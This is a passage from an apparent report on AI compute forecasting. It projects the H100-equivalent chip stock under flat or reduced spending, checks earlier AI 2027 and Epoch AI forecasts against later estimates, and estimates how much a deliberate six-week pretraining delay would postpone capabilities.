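If chip spending stopped rising, compute would still grow, but more slowly. In the earlier illustration, companies add 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million. If spending then stays at its 2026 level, after inflation, and price-performance keeps rising 49 percent a year, companies add 33 × 1.49 ≈ 49 million H100e in 2027, and the stock grows 1.9-fold to 102 million.

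| End of year | Added (million H100e) | Stock (million H100e) | Growth of the stock | Stock if sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Months behind that path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | | 53 | 0 |
| 2027 | 49 | 102 | 1.9 | 137 | 4 |
| 2028 | 73 | 175 | 1.7 | 345 | 9 |
| 2029 | 109 | 285 | 1.6 | 866 | 14 |

Growth would slow gradually towards 1.49 times a year. By the end of 2029 the world would have 5.4 times as much compute as at the end of 2026, enough to run 5.4 times as many copies of a fixed model. That would be only a third of the compute it would have had on the faster path.

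The result depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by 36 to 66 percent a year, which gives a stock of 242 to 350 million H100e at the end of 2029. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the 49 percent estimate includes extra credit for speed with 4-bit numbers. Even if every chip sold before 2026 had stopped working by the end of 2029, the stock would be only 7 percent smaller.

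A fall in spending would have a larger effect at first. If companies halved their spending in 2027 and kept it there, the stock would grow about 1.5-fold in each of the three years and reach 169 million H100e. This assumes chipmakers keep improving their products at the same rate. They might have less money for research, but Nvidia could cut its large profit margins to keep selling chips, which would raise price-performance.

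If spending stayed flat, the leading developers would also reach the limit on their shares much sooner. If the top two held 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and still tried to quadruple their compute every year, they would need 41 percent of the world's total after one year and 96 percent after two.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

Forecasters have underestimated the supply of compute more often than they have overestimated it. In April 2025, AI 2027 projected that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. The table compares its totals with Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2024 and 2025 and with the 2.5-fold path for later years.

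| End of year | AI 2027's forecast (million H100e) | Estimate or current path (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | 137 |

AI 2027's forecast for 2025 was only 10 percent too low because two larger errors partly cancelled. It started from too high a total for 2024, then expected compute to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it actually tripled. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, slightly fewer than the forecast, and about 42 million would be operating at the end of 2026, close to the forecast of 40 million.

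Higher spending explains much of the faster growth. AI 2027 forecast $600 billion of AI data-centre spending in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and the industry is about a year ahead of that. Wall Street analysts also underestimated spending, even over a much shorter period. Their consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

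In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined how large a training run would be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. For each possible limit, it estimated the largest run that limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
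| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time needed for successive training steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, in line with growth of 4 times a year, and that power would become a constraint first. It is too early to test that conclusion, but some of its inputs can now be checked. Epoch AI expected packaging capacity to grow between 30 and 100 percent a year, and capacity grew 87 percent in 2025. The study also expected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e, would need about 1.2 gigawatts if it used only GB200s. If the record keeps doubling every 10 months, it will pass 5 gigawatts in the second half of 2028.

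Epoch AI's forecast for AI power was much too low. It started from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023 and projected growth of about 47 percent a year, which would have given 6.5 gigawatts two years later. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 3.3 gigawatts, and together used less than a fifth of the world's operating compute. Forecasts based on utilities' plans, like the International Energy Agency's, may be too low for the same reason, since developers have found power that those plans didn't include.

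The chips for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP now look easier to obtain than they did in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that such a run would take almost 20 million H100e. That was more than three times the world's supply at the time, but it is only 7 percent of the stock at the end of 2029 in the flat-spending example. If training compute grew 4 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029.

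These checks cover only about two years, during which companies kept raising their spending faster than almost anyone expected. They are good evidence that factories and builders can increase output quickly when spending rises, but they provide little evidence of how accurate the same methods would be in a downturn.

### Deliberate delays

A developer can also choose to slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

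In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

A developer that starts a training run six weeks late can recover some of the lost time, because its compute and training methods improve while it waits. Suppose its compute grows 4-fold and its methods become 3 times as efficient each year. After six weeks, it has 4^(6/52) ≈ 1.17 times as much compute, and its methods are 3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14 times as efficient. A run that would have taken 90 days now takes about 68, so the developer finishes the model about 20 days late instead of 42. In the meantime, it can use the chips for experiments or for reinforcement learning on existing models, which could further reduce the delay's effect on capabilities.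 Other developers can also keep training.

A delay in chip deliveries would be harder to make up. If every delivery worldwide arrived six weeks late, the compute stock would stay six weeks behind its previous path, and no developer could catch up by starting its next run on a larger cluster. A company that postponed training for longer would also be set back more than this calculation suggests if it ran out of useful experiments to run on its chips.
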